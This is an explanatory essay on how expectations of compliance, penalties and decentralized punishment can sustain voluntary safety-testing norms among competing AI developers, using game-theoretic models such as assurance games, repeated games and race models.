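# How expectations of compliance sustain voluntary norms among competing firms

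## Why rival companies might follow a rule that no one enforces

A voluntary norm among competing firms is a costly rule that they follow without being compelled by any authority, largely because each expects the others to follow it too. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars study such rules, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The subject has practical relevance in artificial intelligence, where the few companies that train the most capable models compete for the same customers and no single regulator oversees them all.

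Suppose two AI developers have each just finished a new model. Each can release it today or first spend six weeks testing it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. If both test, neither loses ground to the other. If only one tests, it loses customers, and some of them will not come back. If both release today, neither gains on the other, and two untested models are in use. No law requires the testing, and each firm's managers must decide before they know what the other firm will do.

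Sometimes neither firm will wait, but that depends on facts not yet described and on what each firm's managers believe about the other's managers.

### What a norm is, and what it is not

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms in terms of two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, for instance that a rival will hold its model for six weeks. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, for instance that the rival's managers think a developer ought to test first. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) calls a rule a norm in a group when enough members know that it exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to follow it provided they hold both expectations. Some members also need to believe that others may punish a breach or reward compliance, while the rest comply without that prospect because they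 accept what others expect of them as fair. Following a rule only if one expects enough others to follow it is called conditional compliance, and members can differ in how many others they consider enough.

A norm can therefore exist in an industry even while nobody follows it. Suppose that every developer would test if the others did, but expects the others to release without testing. An outsider would see only untested releases, as in an industry where nobody cared about testing, and the managers might wrongly conclude that their rivals didn't care. *The Rules We Live By* discusses what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately share a view but don't speak up because each takes the others' public behaviour as proof that the others disagree.

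Some of the costly rules that firms follow without a law are bad ones. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's models of job discrimination, in which employers could have made money by hiring cheaply from a racially discriminated group but held back because of discriminatory norms. The models do not measure how often employers behaved that way, but they do describe businesses giving up profit to follow a rule that rests on other people's expectations.

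A shared habit looks like a norm from outside, but firms keep it up whatever their rivals do. A company that copies its data to a second site every night does so because losing the data would be ruinous, and it would continue if every competitor stopped. *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019) calls this kind of habit a custom and groups it with moral rules, which people also follow regardless of what others do. In the six-week case, directors who thought it plainly wrong, or plainly bad business, to release an untested model would test it whatever they expected rivals to do. The test that distinguishes these motives from a norm is what the firm would do if its managers came to believe that rivals had stopped testing.

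Conventions also depend on what others do, but they involve much less temptation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher David Lewis treated a convention as one of several possible ways for people to coordinate in a recurring situation. On his account, everyone conforms, expects others to conform, and wants everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does. A different pattern would have worked if people had settled on it instead, and all of this is common knowledge. In an example from *The Rules We Live By*, traders on a stock-exchange floor follow a convention when they show with their fingers how many shares they want. A trader who invented her own signals would fail to trade, but no one would reproach her. A developer whose rival is busy testing, by contrast, may gain by breaking the rule.

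The distinction between conventions and norms is not perfectly sharp. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people come to expect conformity and reproach those who depart from it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, and that people could keep up a convention without thinking that anyone ought to. The six-week rule is partly conventional in any case, since the firms need to settle on some number and there is no inherent reason to prefer six weeks to five or seven.

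Laws differ from norms in where they come from and how they are enforced. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a legal rule as an explicit command of the state that specifies whom it binds and what happens to those who disobey. A minimum-wage statute is an example. By contrast, in a case that Bicchieri and Sontuoso take from the economist George Akerlof, employees refuse to help train newcomers whom the employer has hired below the going wage, because they would lose their reputation among their colleagues if they helped. The employer has a reason not to undercut wages in both cases, but only the statute needs an inspector to enforce it.

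A price-fixing cartel is harder to distinguish from a testing norm. Two cement makers who agree to keep prices high are each tempted to undercut the other secretly, so their agreement depends on each expecting the other to comply. Bicchieri's definition doesn't exclude such an agreement, and she notes that many norms are harmful. The cartel differs from a testing norm in its purpose, which is to take more money from customers by restricting competition, and competition law forbids it. A joint promise to hold back products for six weeks also restricts competition temporarily, whatever its purpose, so developers considering one have to take competition law seriously.

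All these definitions are about people, so applying them to companies requires caution. A company has no beliefs apart from those of its directors, managers and staff, and "the firm expects" is shorthand for the belief on which those people act. They may disagree with each other, and shareholders may press them to pursue profit, a pressure not faced by a person deciding whether to keep a promise.

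### Two versions of the six-week case

A rule is self-enforcing when each party finds it best to follow the rule, given that it expects the others to follow it. Such expectations help bring about what they predict. Bicchieri gives the example of a stock market in which everyone comes to believe that a crash will happen within a month, so everyone sells and the market crashes. The same mechanism can sustain a good rule, such as testing, when all firms expect each other to follow it, or a harmful rush when they all expect each other to hurry.

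Whether testing is self-enforcing depends on what a firm gains by skipping the test while its rival waits.

Suppose that customers buy from whichever firm releases first and sign long contracts. A firm that skips testing then wins customers from a rival that tests, and avoids losing its own to a rival that skips. So each firm does better by breaking the rule, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both tested, because a serious accident with either model would hurt them both. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they get heavier sentences than if both had kept silent.

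The incentives change if few customers switch during the six weeks, and if a firm that alone skips the test takes the whole blame when something goes wrong and loses the trust of its large buyers. A firm that skips the test while its rival tests then loses more than it gains, so testing is best if the rival tests. Testing is still a poor choice if the rival does not, because the firm that waits alone loses some sales and the rival's untested model may cause an accident that damages the whole industry anyway. This is an assurance game, in which complying is best if the others comply and breaking the rule is best if they do not. It is also called the stag hunt, after an example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters eat best if they all go after the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to catch a hare, which he can do alone.

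| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice if the rival tests | Release at once | Test |
| Best choice if the rival releases at once | Release at once | Release at once |
| Can confidence in the rival be enough? | No, if the firms meet only once and care only about their own gains | Yes, if it is strong enough |

An observer cannot tell from firms' behaviour alone which game they are playing. Two firms that both skip the test may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may be in an assurance game and distrust each other. Their incentives may also differ, since a developer with a secure lead might have little to gain from six weeks' head start, while one struggling for customers might have everything to gain. The remedy depends on which game they are in. Convincing each firm that the other will wait can be enough in an assurance game, but it does not help in a prisoner's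 dilemma and may even hurt, because a firm that is sure its rival will wait can skip the test and take the rival's customers. Bicchieri makes the general point that expecting everyone to cooperate may not be enough to secure cooperation when a lone cheat would profit greatly.

Each way out of the dilemma changes the game, and one of them is repetition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the economist Robert Sugden's example of two academics who exchange houses every summer. Leaving the other's house in a mess is easier than cleaning it, but because they will swap again, each can make care for the other's house depend on how the other has behaved. Developers also meet repeatedly, with every new model. Another way out is punishment by outsiders, which reduces what a firm gains by being the only one to skip the rule.

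Bicchieri argues that a norm can itself change which outcome people prefer. A person who accepts the norm, and whose two expectations are met, ranks mutual compliance first, above getting ahead of a complying partner. For two such people, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game with one good stable outcome and one bad one. In Bicchieri and Sontuoso's version, a breach lowers a player's satisfaction by the largest loss it causes any other player, multiplied by how much the first player cares about the norm. A player who does not care about the norm at all still faces the original dilemma.

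*The Rules We Live By* names three motives for following a norm: fear of punishment, the wish to please, and the acceptance of others' expectations as reasonable. Fear of punishment applies easily to companies, since losing contracts and staff costs them money. The other two motives are plausible for a founder or a researcher but much less so for a board that answers to investors. Bicchieri presents the account as a reconstruction of how following norms could be rational, and she does not claim that people consciously reason this way. The account shows that a norm could rescue the six-week test, but we need evidence to tell whether the people who run developers have the preferences it requires.

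This kind of compliance is also fragile, because a firm willing to follow the norm has to guess whether its rival is willing too. If the rival then releases early, the firm becomes less confident that it is, and may go back to skipping tests itself.

### Promises in private and in public

If compliance depends so much on what firms expect their rivals to do, the obvious step is for them to talk to each other, and how they talk matters a good deal.

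With a third developer in the case, private promises may not be enough to prevent an early release. The head of the first firm calls the second and promises to test for six weeks if both other firms do the same, then makes the same call to the third. Both now know of her promise, but the second firm cannot be sure that the third got a call. It may fear that the third, having heard nothing, will release at once, which would void the promise and leave the second waiting alone. The third may have the same fear about the second, so both might release even though each received the promise.

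If she had made the promise with both rivals in the room, each would have heard it and seen the other hear it. The promise would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between private and common knowledge with students who each privately know that their instructor will be late. Each student may think no other student knows until someone announces it to the class.

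A firm's announcement makes it common knowledge that the firm made a promise, but not that it will keep it. The same entry includes David Hume's example of two farmers who need each other's help with harvests that ripen at different times. The farmer with the later harvest foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once his own corn is in. She therefore does not help him, and both lose part of their crop even though they understand each other perfectly well. Two developers whose models are ready at different times would face the same problem, because the first to wait gives up sales before it sees whether the second will wait too.

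The firms must also mean the same thing by the promise. They might disagree about whether a "preview" for selected customers in the second week breaks it, or whether tests by the firm's own staff count. Zdybel, in *Spontaneous norms among heterogeneous agents*, separates this problem of shared understanding from the problem of temptation and models both. Two buyers deal repeatedly with sellers who sometimes deliver late or send poor goods. A seller makes amends only if both buyers object. Neither buyer knows for certain which faults the other minds, and a buyer whose own delivery was fine is tempted not to object. In the model, the buyers' initial beliefs about each other strongly influence which faults they end up punishing together. The resulting norms survive small disturbances to those beliefs but collapse under large ones. The model is simple, with only two buyers and one faulty delivery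 at a time, but it is relevant to developers, who may agree that testing matters and still disagree about what counts as a test.

Three questions therefore need evidence from actual firms. When is a firm's belief that its rivals will comply enough by itself to make it comply too, and how strong must that belief be? Where belief is not enough, when does enforcement help by making each firm confident that the others will comply? And can rivals gain that confidence without a single regulator, if the only pressure on them comes from one another and from customers, staff, insurers and the public, each acting separately?

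## Models in which believing that others comply is enough

How much a firm must trust its rival before it will wait six weeks depends on what it earns from each outcome. Suppose the two developers earn 8 each if both test and 3 each if both release immediately. If only one tests, it earns nothing and the other earns 6. These numbers represent profit, in arbitrary units, after the costs of accidents and lost trust.

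Suppose a firm's managers believe that the rival will test with probability p. The firm's expected payoff is 8p if it tests and 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p, if it skips. Testing is at least as good as skipping when 8p ≥ 3 + 3p, or when p is at least 0.6. This value is the firm's belief threshold, the lowest probability of others' compliance at which complying is its best choice. Managers who think the rival is 70 per cent likely to test expect 5.6 from testing and 5.1 from skipping, so they test. At 50 per cent they expect 4 from testing and 4.5 from skipping, so they skip, even though they would much prefer that both firms test.

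In this model, no one punishes a firm for skipping tests. Both firms test if each firm's managers put the probability that the other will test above 0.6, and neither does if both put the probability below 0.6.

Now suppose a firm that skips testing while its rival tests earns 10 instead of 6, as it might if customers signed long contracts. Skipping is then worth 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p, which exceeds the 8p from testing by 3 − p. As the firm's confidence that its rival will test rises from none to complete, the advantage of skipping falls only from 3 to 2. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which no belief about the rival makes testing the best choice.

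| | Lone skipper earns 6 | Lone skipper earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms test | 8 each | 8 each |
| Firm tests, rival skips | 0 for the firm | 0 for the firm |
| Firm skips, rival tests | 6 for the firm | 10 for the firm |
| Both firms skip | 3 each | 3 each |
| Belief threshold | 0.6 | None |

With these payoffs, testing earns a firm 3 less than skipping if its rival skips, and 2 more if its rival tests. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, 3/(3 + 2). If a firm that skips alone earns 10, testing earns 2 less than skipping even when the rival tests, so there is no threshold.

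The sizes of the payoffs matter here, but discussions of AI races usually give only their order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes the common view that the pace of AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, presents payoff tables but warns readers to take little from the numbers beyond their order. That order determines which game the firms are in but almost nothing about how much trust they need. If the lone tester earned 2.9 instead of 0, the game would still be an assurance game, but the threshold would fall to about 0.05. If the lone skipper earned 7.9 instead of 6, the threshold would rise to about 0.97. Outsiders don't know these payoffs for any real release, and the developers may not know them well either.

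Public statements are weak evidence of which game firms are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. A sincere executive in an assurance game would give that answer, but so might one in a prisoner's dilemma, who would also like his rivals to pause.

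### Six firms instead of two

Suppose six developers face the rule and a single skipper spoils the result for everyone who tested. A tester earns 8 if all five others test and nothing otherwise, while a skipper earns 6 if all five others test and 3 otherwise. Experimenters call this a weakest-link game. Testing is still worthwhile only if a firm's managers see at least a 0.6 probability that all five others will test. If they think that rivals decide independently and are equally likely to test, they must put each rival's probability of testing at about 0.90 or higher, the fifth root of 0.6. A probability of 0.6 for each rival, which was enough with two firms, gives only an 8 per cent chance that all five test.

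The requirement is this strict because the rivals choose independently. If all five took their cue from the same large developer or published standard, their choices would move together, and if they all did the same thing, trusting them at 0.6 would be enough again. The requirement also depends on how much harm one firm does by skipping tests. If testers still earned 8 when a single firm skipped, and lost everything only when two or more did, the trust needed in each rival would drop to about 0.64. Firms therefore need far less confidence in each other when their industry can absorb one careless member than when a single accident would discredit it.

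### Why the better outcome can lose

When the lone skipper earns 6, the firms may not settle on testing, even though both prefer joint testing to joint skipping by 8 to 3. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an outcome risk-dominant, in a game with two stable outcomes, when it is the safer choice for players who are very unsure of each other. In a symmetric game such as the six-week case, the risk-dominant choice is the one that pays more on average when the other player is equally likely to do either thing. At even odds, testing is worth 4 and skipping 4.5, so skipping is risk-dominant. The same is true whenever the belief threshold is above one half.

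This matters because the firms may not be able to simply agree to expect the better outcome. Global games, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs, explain why. Suppose that testing brings a firm an extra benefit x whatever its rival does, such as the value of faults that its engineers fix before customers find them. The true x is the same for both firms, and each firm's engineers estimate it with a small error. If x is above 3, a firm should test even if it is certain that its rival will skip. If x is below −2, as it could be if testing badly disrupts the firm's work, the firm should skip even if it is certain that its rival will test. Between those values, both outcomes would be self-enforcing if x were common knowledge.

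If a firm's estimate is just under 3, its rival's is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival's estimate is above 3 and the rival will test regardless. At even odds, testing is worth 4 + x, here nearly 7, and skipping is worth 4.5, so the firm tests too. A firm with a slightly lower estimate then also faces at least an even chance that its rival will test, so it tests as well. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until x = 0.5, below which even odds no longer justify testing. Similar reasoning, starting with the firms below −2 that skip regardless, shows that firms with estimates below 0.5 skip. In the original case x is 0, so both firms skip, although each is nearly certain that both would earn more if they tested together.

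Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme with proving in 1993 that, in games with two players and two choices, only the risk-dominant outcome remains when the errors are small. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) describe the corresponding result for larger groups, in which players act as if they had "diffuse" beliefs, treating every level of participation by the others as equally likely. Economists have applied the theory to currency attacks, where a speculator profits only if enough others attack too.

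Managers surely do not reason through such a chain, and the proof needs some estimates so extreme that a firm would act the same way whatever its rival did. The proof would also fail if everyone knew x exactly and knew that everyone else knew it. The calculation is useful because it identifies the payoff that causes the trouble, which is what a firm earns when it tests alone. If that payoff were anything above 1 instead of zero, testing would become risk-dominant. Large customers could raise it that far by staying with a developer that was still testing, without punishing the one that had released.

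### When the firms meet again

Repetition can sustain testing even when a firm that skips alone earns 10. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff at the next release, as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is high when managers are patient, when releases follow each other quickly and when another comparable release is likely. Suppose the rival either tests until some firm skips a test and then skips at every later release, or always skips.

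Against a rival that tests until the first breach, a firm that always tests earns 8 at every release, worth 8/(1 − d) in total. A firm that skips earns 10 once and 3 at every later release, worth 10 + 3d/(1 − d). Testing is at least as good as skipping if d is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. Against a rival that always skips, a firm that tests earns 3 less at the first release than it would by skipping, and then skips too. Together, the two cases give a belief threshold of 3(1 − d)/(1 + 4d), where the belief is now the probability that the rival is the kind that tests until the first breach.

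| Total value to the firm | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests; rival tests until the first breach | 11.4 | 16 | 40 |
| Skips; rival tests until the first breach | 11.3 | 13 | 22 |
| Tests at first; rival always skips | 1.3 | 3 | 12 |
| Always skips; rival always skips | 4.3 | 6 | 15 |
| Belief threshold | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Each column of the table is an assurance game. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also observe that, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the promise of reciprocity raises the value of cooperating today and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betraying a rival that cooperates. A firm with d at 0.8 should risk a test even if it thinks the rival is probably a cheat, because it loses 3 once if it is wrong and gains 18 if it is right. With d at 0.3, it should test only if it is nearly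 certain that the rival isn't a cheat. But patience doesn't guarantee that both firms test, because if each expects the other always to skip, each is right to skip however patient it is.

A race to build very powerful AI may have a decisive finish, after which no firm needs the others' cooperation. That possibility lowers d. Suppose managers would put d at 0.8 if another release were certain, but think there is a 50 per cent chance that the current model will decide the race. Then d falls to 0.4, and the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.69. At a 65 per cent chance, d is 0.28, and no amount of trust is enough. A decisive finish also raises the reward for skipping. If the lone skipper earned 50 instead of 10, joint testing would need a d of about 0.89. Joint testing would be hardest to sustain if firms knew which release would be the last. No firm would have a reason to test at that release,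 so none would lose any cooperation by skipping at the one before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier release.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a severe version of this objection. In its model, the winner of the race gains a large advantage, and the prospect of coming second makes waiting so unattractive that the players race no matter how large the catastrophe they all risk. In 2019, Askell and her co-authors, all three then at OpenAI, called the case for a definite finish speculative. They thought AI development might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which firms keep interacting. But they accepted that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game played only once.

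Whether the risk of a shared disaster can restrain a race depends on how firms profit from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race and cannot sustain joint restraint. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep their capability in step with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both self-enforcing, as in an assurance game. Patience favours restraint here too, as does faster progress in safety. But in the version where risk rises in proportion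 to the gap between capability and safety knowledge, racing can remain self-enforcing even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

So a large enough disaster deters racing in this model but not in *Strategic Preemption*, mostly because the two models make different assumptions about whether coming first ends the contest. If a firm can be overtaken next year, it has future profits to protect, and a rival can retaliate by reducing them. We can't determine from the models which assumption fits AI, and managers who believe that coming first ends the contest will act as if it does.

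### Breaches that rivals cannot see

The calculation for repeated releases assumed that each firm sees at once whether the other tested. In practice, a rival sees only the product and perhaps a published report. If the product fails embarrassingly, the developer may have skipped its tests, or it may have tested properly and been unlucky.

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members agree to hold back output to keep the price high, but can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member overproduces or if demand is weak. They keep to the agreement until the price drops below a trigger level, then all produce freely for a fixed period before holding back again. In the model no member ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough to push the price below the trigger.

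The firms punish low prices even when they all have good reason to believe their rivals are honest. If they forgave every low price, overproducing would carry no penalty and they would all start doing it. Once the price war has begun, a member that limited its output alone would only lose money.

The same reasoning applies to testing. Suppose that the lone skipper earns 10, and that a visible failure follows one release in ten when both firms tested and one in two when either skipped. The firms test until the first failure and skip from then on. A firm that skips gains 2 today and raises the probability of a failure by 0.4. After a failure, it loses all future joint testing, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9d) valued at the next release. Skipping is therefore unprofitable if 0.4d × 5/(1 − 0.9d) is at least 2, which requires d to be at least 0.53. With perfect observation, 0.29 was enough. Imperfect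 observation also hurts firms that always test. With d at 0.8, the arrangement is worth about 33 to each of them instead of 40, because it collapses after ten releases on average even if neither firm skips. The firms could instead skip for only a few releases after a failure and then resume testing, as Green and Porter's cartel resumes its restraint, but a shorter punishment deters less.

Inspection improves the signal. If inspectors raise the alarm nine times in ten when a firm has skipped testing and one time in fifty when both have tested, the required d falls to 0.31, not far above the figure for perfect observation. Inspectors can also report which firm skipped. In an industry of six, the other five could then withdraw cooperation from that firm and keep the rule among themselves, whereas with an anonymous signal they could only retaliate against everybody.

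Better inspection does not help when a company breaks an agreement unintentionally, or when the agreement is too unclear to draw a sharp line between keeping it and breaking it. Askell and her co-authors list both problems among the shortcomings of their analysis, noting that a company may invest too little in safety because it fails to foresee the consequences. Following the political scientist Robert Axelrod, they suggest that some forgiveness can be worthwhile because it stops one mistake or misreading from starting a cycle of distrust. The calculation above assumes permanent punishment, so it leaves no room for forgiveness.

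Delay causes a different problem, which Fudenberg and Koh examine in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms are developing a dangerous technology, and a firm that stops cannot restart. While either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each would rather stop if the other does, but learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. When the delay tends to be long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival found out and stopped too.

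In the next version of the model, each firm doubts whether the other would ever stop. With the illustrative parameters and an average delay of two units of time, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never stops 0.74. A firm that continues until it has confirmed that its rival stopped gets 5.45. In the formula from the six-week case, the loss from testing alone instead of skipping together becomes 0.44 (1.18 minus 0.74), the gain from stopping together instead of waiting for confirmation is 4.55 (10 minus 5.45), and the threshold is about 0.09. A firm can thus be right to stop even if it thinks its rival will probably never do so, because disaster is so likely in this illustration that racing forever is worth little. However, racing forever also remains self-enforcing when trust is this low. It is no longer a safe prediction once the probability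 exceeds about 0.17, because a firm then gains by stopping first and relying on its rival to follow.

In this model, faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also means that a firm that has not stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, which tempts both firms to wait. In the illustration, a firm that gives its rival an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop can stop together with it if the average delay is above about 2.3 units of time or below about 0.56, but not in between. A small increase in transparency can therefore be worse than no increase, although nobody has shown that real developers are in that range.

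### What makes cooperation easier, and whether openness does

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate, by which they mean maintaining an acceptable investment in responsible development. Each factor corresponds to a number in the six-week case where the lone skipper earns 6. High Trust is p, and the other four are payoffs. In this case, a one-point change in any of these payoffs lowers the belief threshold from 0.6 to 0.5.

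| Factor | What it means in the six-week case | Change that lowers the threshold to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | The probability p that the rival will test | None; it helps the firm reach the threshold |
| Shared Upside | What each earns if both test | From 8 to 9 |
| Low Exposure | What a firm earns if it tests alone | From 0 to 1 |
| Low Advantage | What a firm earns if it skips alone | From 6 to 5 |
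| Shared Downside | What each earns if both skip | From 3 to 2 |

When a firm that skips testing alone earns 10, only some of the factors can make joint testing self-enforcing. A firm that is sure its rival will test gets 8 for testing and 10 for skipping, and neither protecting the firm that tests alone nor making joint skipping more painful changes those payoffs. Only a larger Shared Upside or a smaller advantage from skipping alone can make testing the better choice. Askell and her co-authors argue more generally that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

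Outside pressure usually affects several factors together. Liability for accidents and fines for skipping safety tests reduce what a firm earns by skipping them, whether it skips alone or with the others. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the earnings of firms that test. Trust and payoffs also influence each other, since a firm that sees its rival gain more from testing has reason to think the rival will test. Askell and her co-authors expect this to produce cycles in which one company's visible trust or distrust encourages the same in the other.

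They also argue that companies should be able to show one another that they follow the rules, for instance by publishing how they decide on releases, explaining particular decisions, admitting outside visitors or letting others examine individual systems. They think this openness makes a firm less likely to end up cooperating alone, reduces the temptation to cheat and gives others reason to believe what a company says about itself. They recommend extending openness gradually, so that no single step offers a large reward for cheating, and they reject full transparency because some code, private data and easily misused systems should stay closed.

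An older model seems to contradict them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

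The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, the formulas give zero risk if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. A small cut in safety would then raise a team's chance of winning too little to justify the extra danger, so both choose full safety. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent, because weaker teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. If both know both capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which is just low enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, it runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

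In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But knowing the rival's capability as well is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. The argument against disclosure is therefore strongest when the teams are bitter rivals and skill matters a good deal compared with risk-taking.

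Armstrong and colleagues and Askell and colleagues mostly discuss different information. In the race model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while the openness that Askell and colleagues want would let companies learn how carefully their rivals behave. A team in the race model has no use for the second kind of information, because the race happens once, everyone settles on a level of safety before it ends, and nobody can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one afterwards. A careless team also suffers no more than the others when things go wrong, since, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model gives every firm zero after a disaster. The race model leaves out the blame that fell on the lone skipper in the six-week case, which helped turn the dilemma into an assurance game. Armstrong and colleagues do note that secrecy can get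 in the way of building trust when the teams need an agreement.

In practice, it is hard for a firm to show that it is complying without also revealing its capabilities. A report on whether a new model can help with dangerous tasks is evidence that its developer tested it, but rivals can also learn from it how good the model is. The report may do harm if rivals can respond only by hurrying their own release, but even news about capability can support restraint if they can respond at every later release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them. They find that a longer lag between development and deployment makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons the slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

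## Models in which enforcement works by changing beliefs

A penalty too small to deter a firm that expects no one else to comply can still make a firm with other expectations comply. In the six-week case, where a lone skipper earns 6, suppose that skipping now also brings an expected penalty f, equal to the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If one skipper in ten pays a fine of 10, for example, f is 1. If the rival tests with probability p, testing still earns 8p on average, but skipping earns 3 + 3p − f. The belief threshold therefore drops from 0.6 to (3 − f)/5.

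With a penalty f of 1, the threshold is 0.4. Managers who think their rival is 50 per cent likely to test still expect 4 from testing, but now expect 3.5 from skipping instead of 4.5, so they switch to testing. The same penalty does not change the choice of a firm that is certain its rival will skip, because being the only one to test earns it nothing and skipping still earns it 2. Deterring that firm requires an f of 3.

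The rival faces the penalty too, and if everyone knows this, each firm has a reason to trust the other more. In the global-games argument, each firm makes whichever choice is better if the other is equally likely to test or skip. A penalty f of just over 0.5 is then enough to move both firms from skipping to testing, about a sixth of the penalty needed when trust is absent.

Trust helps much less when the lone skipper earns 10. Skipping is then worth 3 + 7p − f, so if the penalty f is below 2, skipping is the better choice even for a firm that is sure its rival will test. A penalty between 2 and 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which testing is better if p is above 3 − f. If the penalty is above 3, testing is best whatever the rival does.

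A penalty can also reduce testing if its announcement makes firms trust each other less. Suppose that in the first version two firms are testing and each trusts the other at 0.7. A regulator then introduces a penalty of f = 1 and explains that many firms have been skipping their tests. If trust falls to 0.3, testing is worth 2.4 and skipping 2.9, so both firms stop testing despite the penalty. The penalty lowers the level of trust needed for testing from 0.6 to 0.4, but trust has fallen below that.

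### Punishment by customers who disagree about what is wrong

If no authority can impose the penalty, customers, rivals and others must impose it, each deciding separately whether to punish. In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell, and the political scientist Barry Weingast model how they might do this. In the model, two buyers deal repeatedly with the same seller and pay in advance each period. The seller sometimes gets a chance to save money by performing badly, and a buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

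Suppose the seller charges each of two buyers 10, proper performance costs 5 per buyer, and the seller values next period's profits at 0.9 of today's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only the victim boycotts in the next period, the seller loses a profit of 5, worth 4.5 today, so cheating still pays. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses profits worth 9 today and does better by performing properly. The victim therefore needs the other buyer to join the boycott, although that buyer has suffered no harm and, in the model, has no feelings about fairness.

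As in Zdybel's model, neither buyer knows which faults the other minds. Each judges performance by her own standards, which depend on her business and which outsiders can't work out with reasonable effort. The second buyer therefore can't tell when she is supposed to join a boycott, and the seller can't tell which savings will provoke one. Letting the victim announce that she has been wronged doesn't solve the problem, because the seller still can't predict what will lead her to announce it.

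Hadfield and Weingast add a public body that classifies conduct as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. Both buyers boycott the seller for one period whenever it does something the rules classify as wrongful, whichever buyer was the victim. The seller can consult the same rules beforehand, so it avoids that conduct.

The buyer who suffered no harm gives up a period's trade if she joins the boycott, but she joins to protect her own future deliveries. Only she knows whether the body's rulings still match her own standards often enough to be worth supporting, so the others have to judge by what she does. If she keeps buying, the first buyer concludes that joint punishment is over and stops boycotting too, and the seller goes back to cheating them both.

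The body does not have to agree with her about everything. Suppose that a proper delivery is worth 15 to each buyer and that an undeterred seller would cheat her one time in five. Trade without deterrence earns her an average of 2 a period (0.8 × 15 − 10), and trade with complete deterrence would earn her 5. If the body condemns a share r of the acts she considers wrong, she earns 2 + 3r once the seller fears a joint boycott. Giving up 2 today is then worthwhile if r is at least 0.07 at a discount factor of 0.9, or at least 0.44 at a discount factor of 0.6.

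Starting the arrangement is harder than keeping it going. In the 2011 version, one buyer begins the boycott alone, names the rules she is relying on, and continues for a second period, hoping the other will join. If she thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of joining, she needs an r of at least 0.31 at a discount factor of 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.6, she would not start even if the body agreed with her completely, although both buyers would support the same body if it were already working. An industry might therefore lack such a body only because nobody wants to be the first to act on its rulings.

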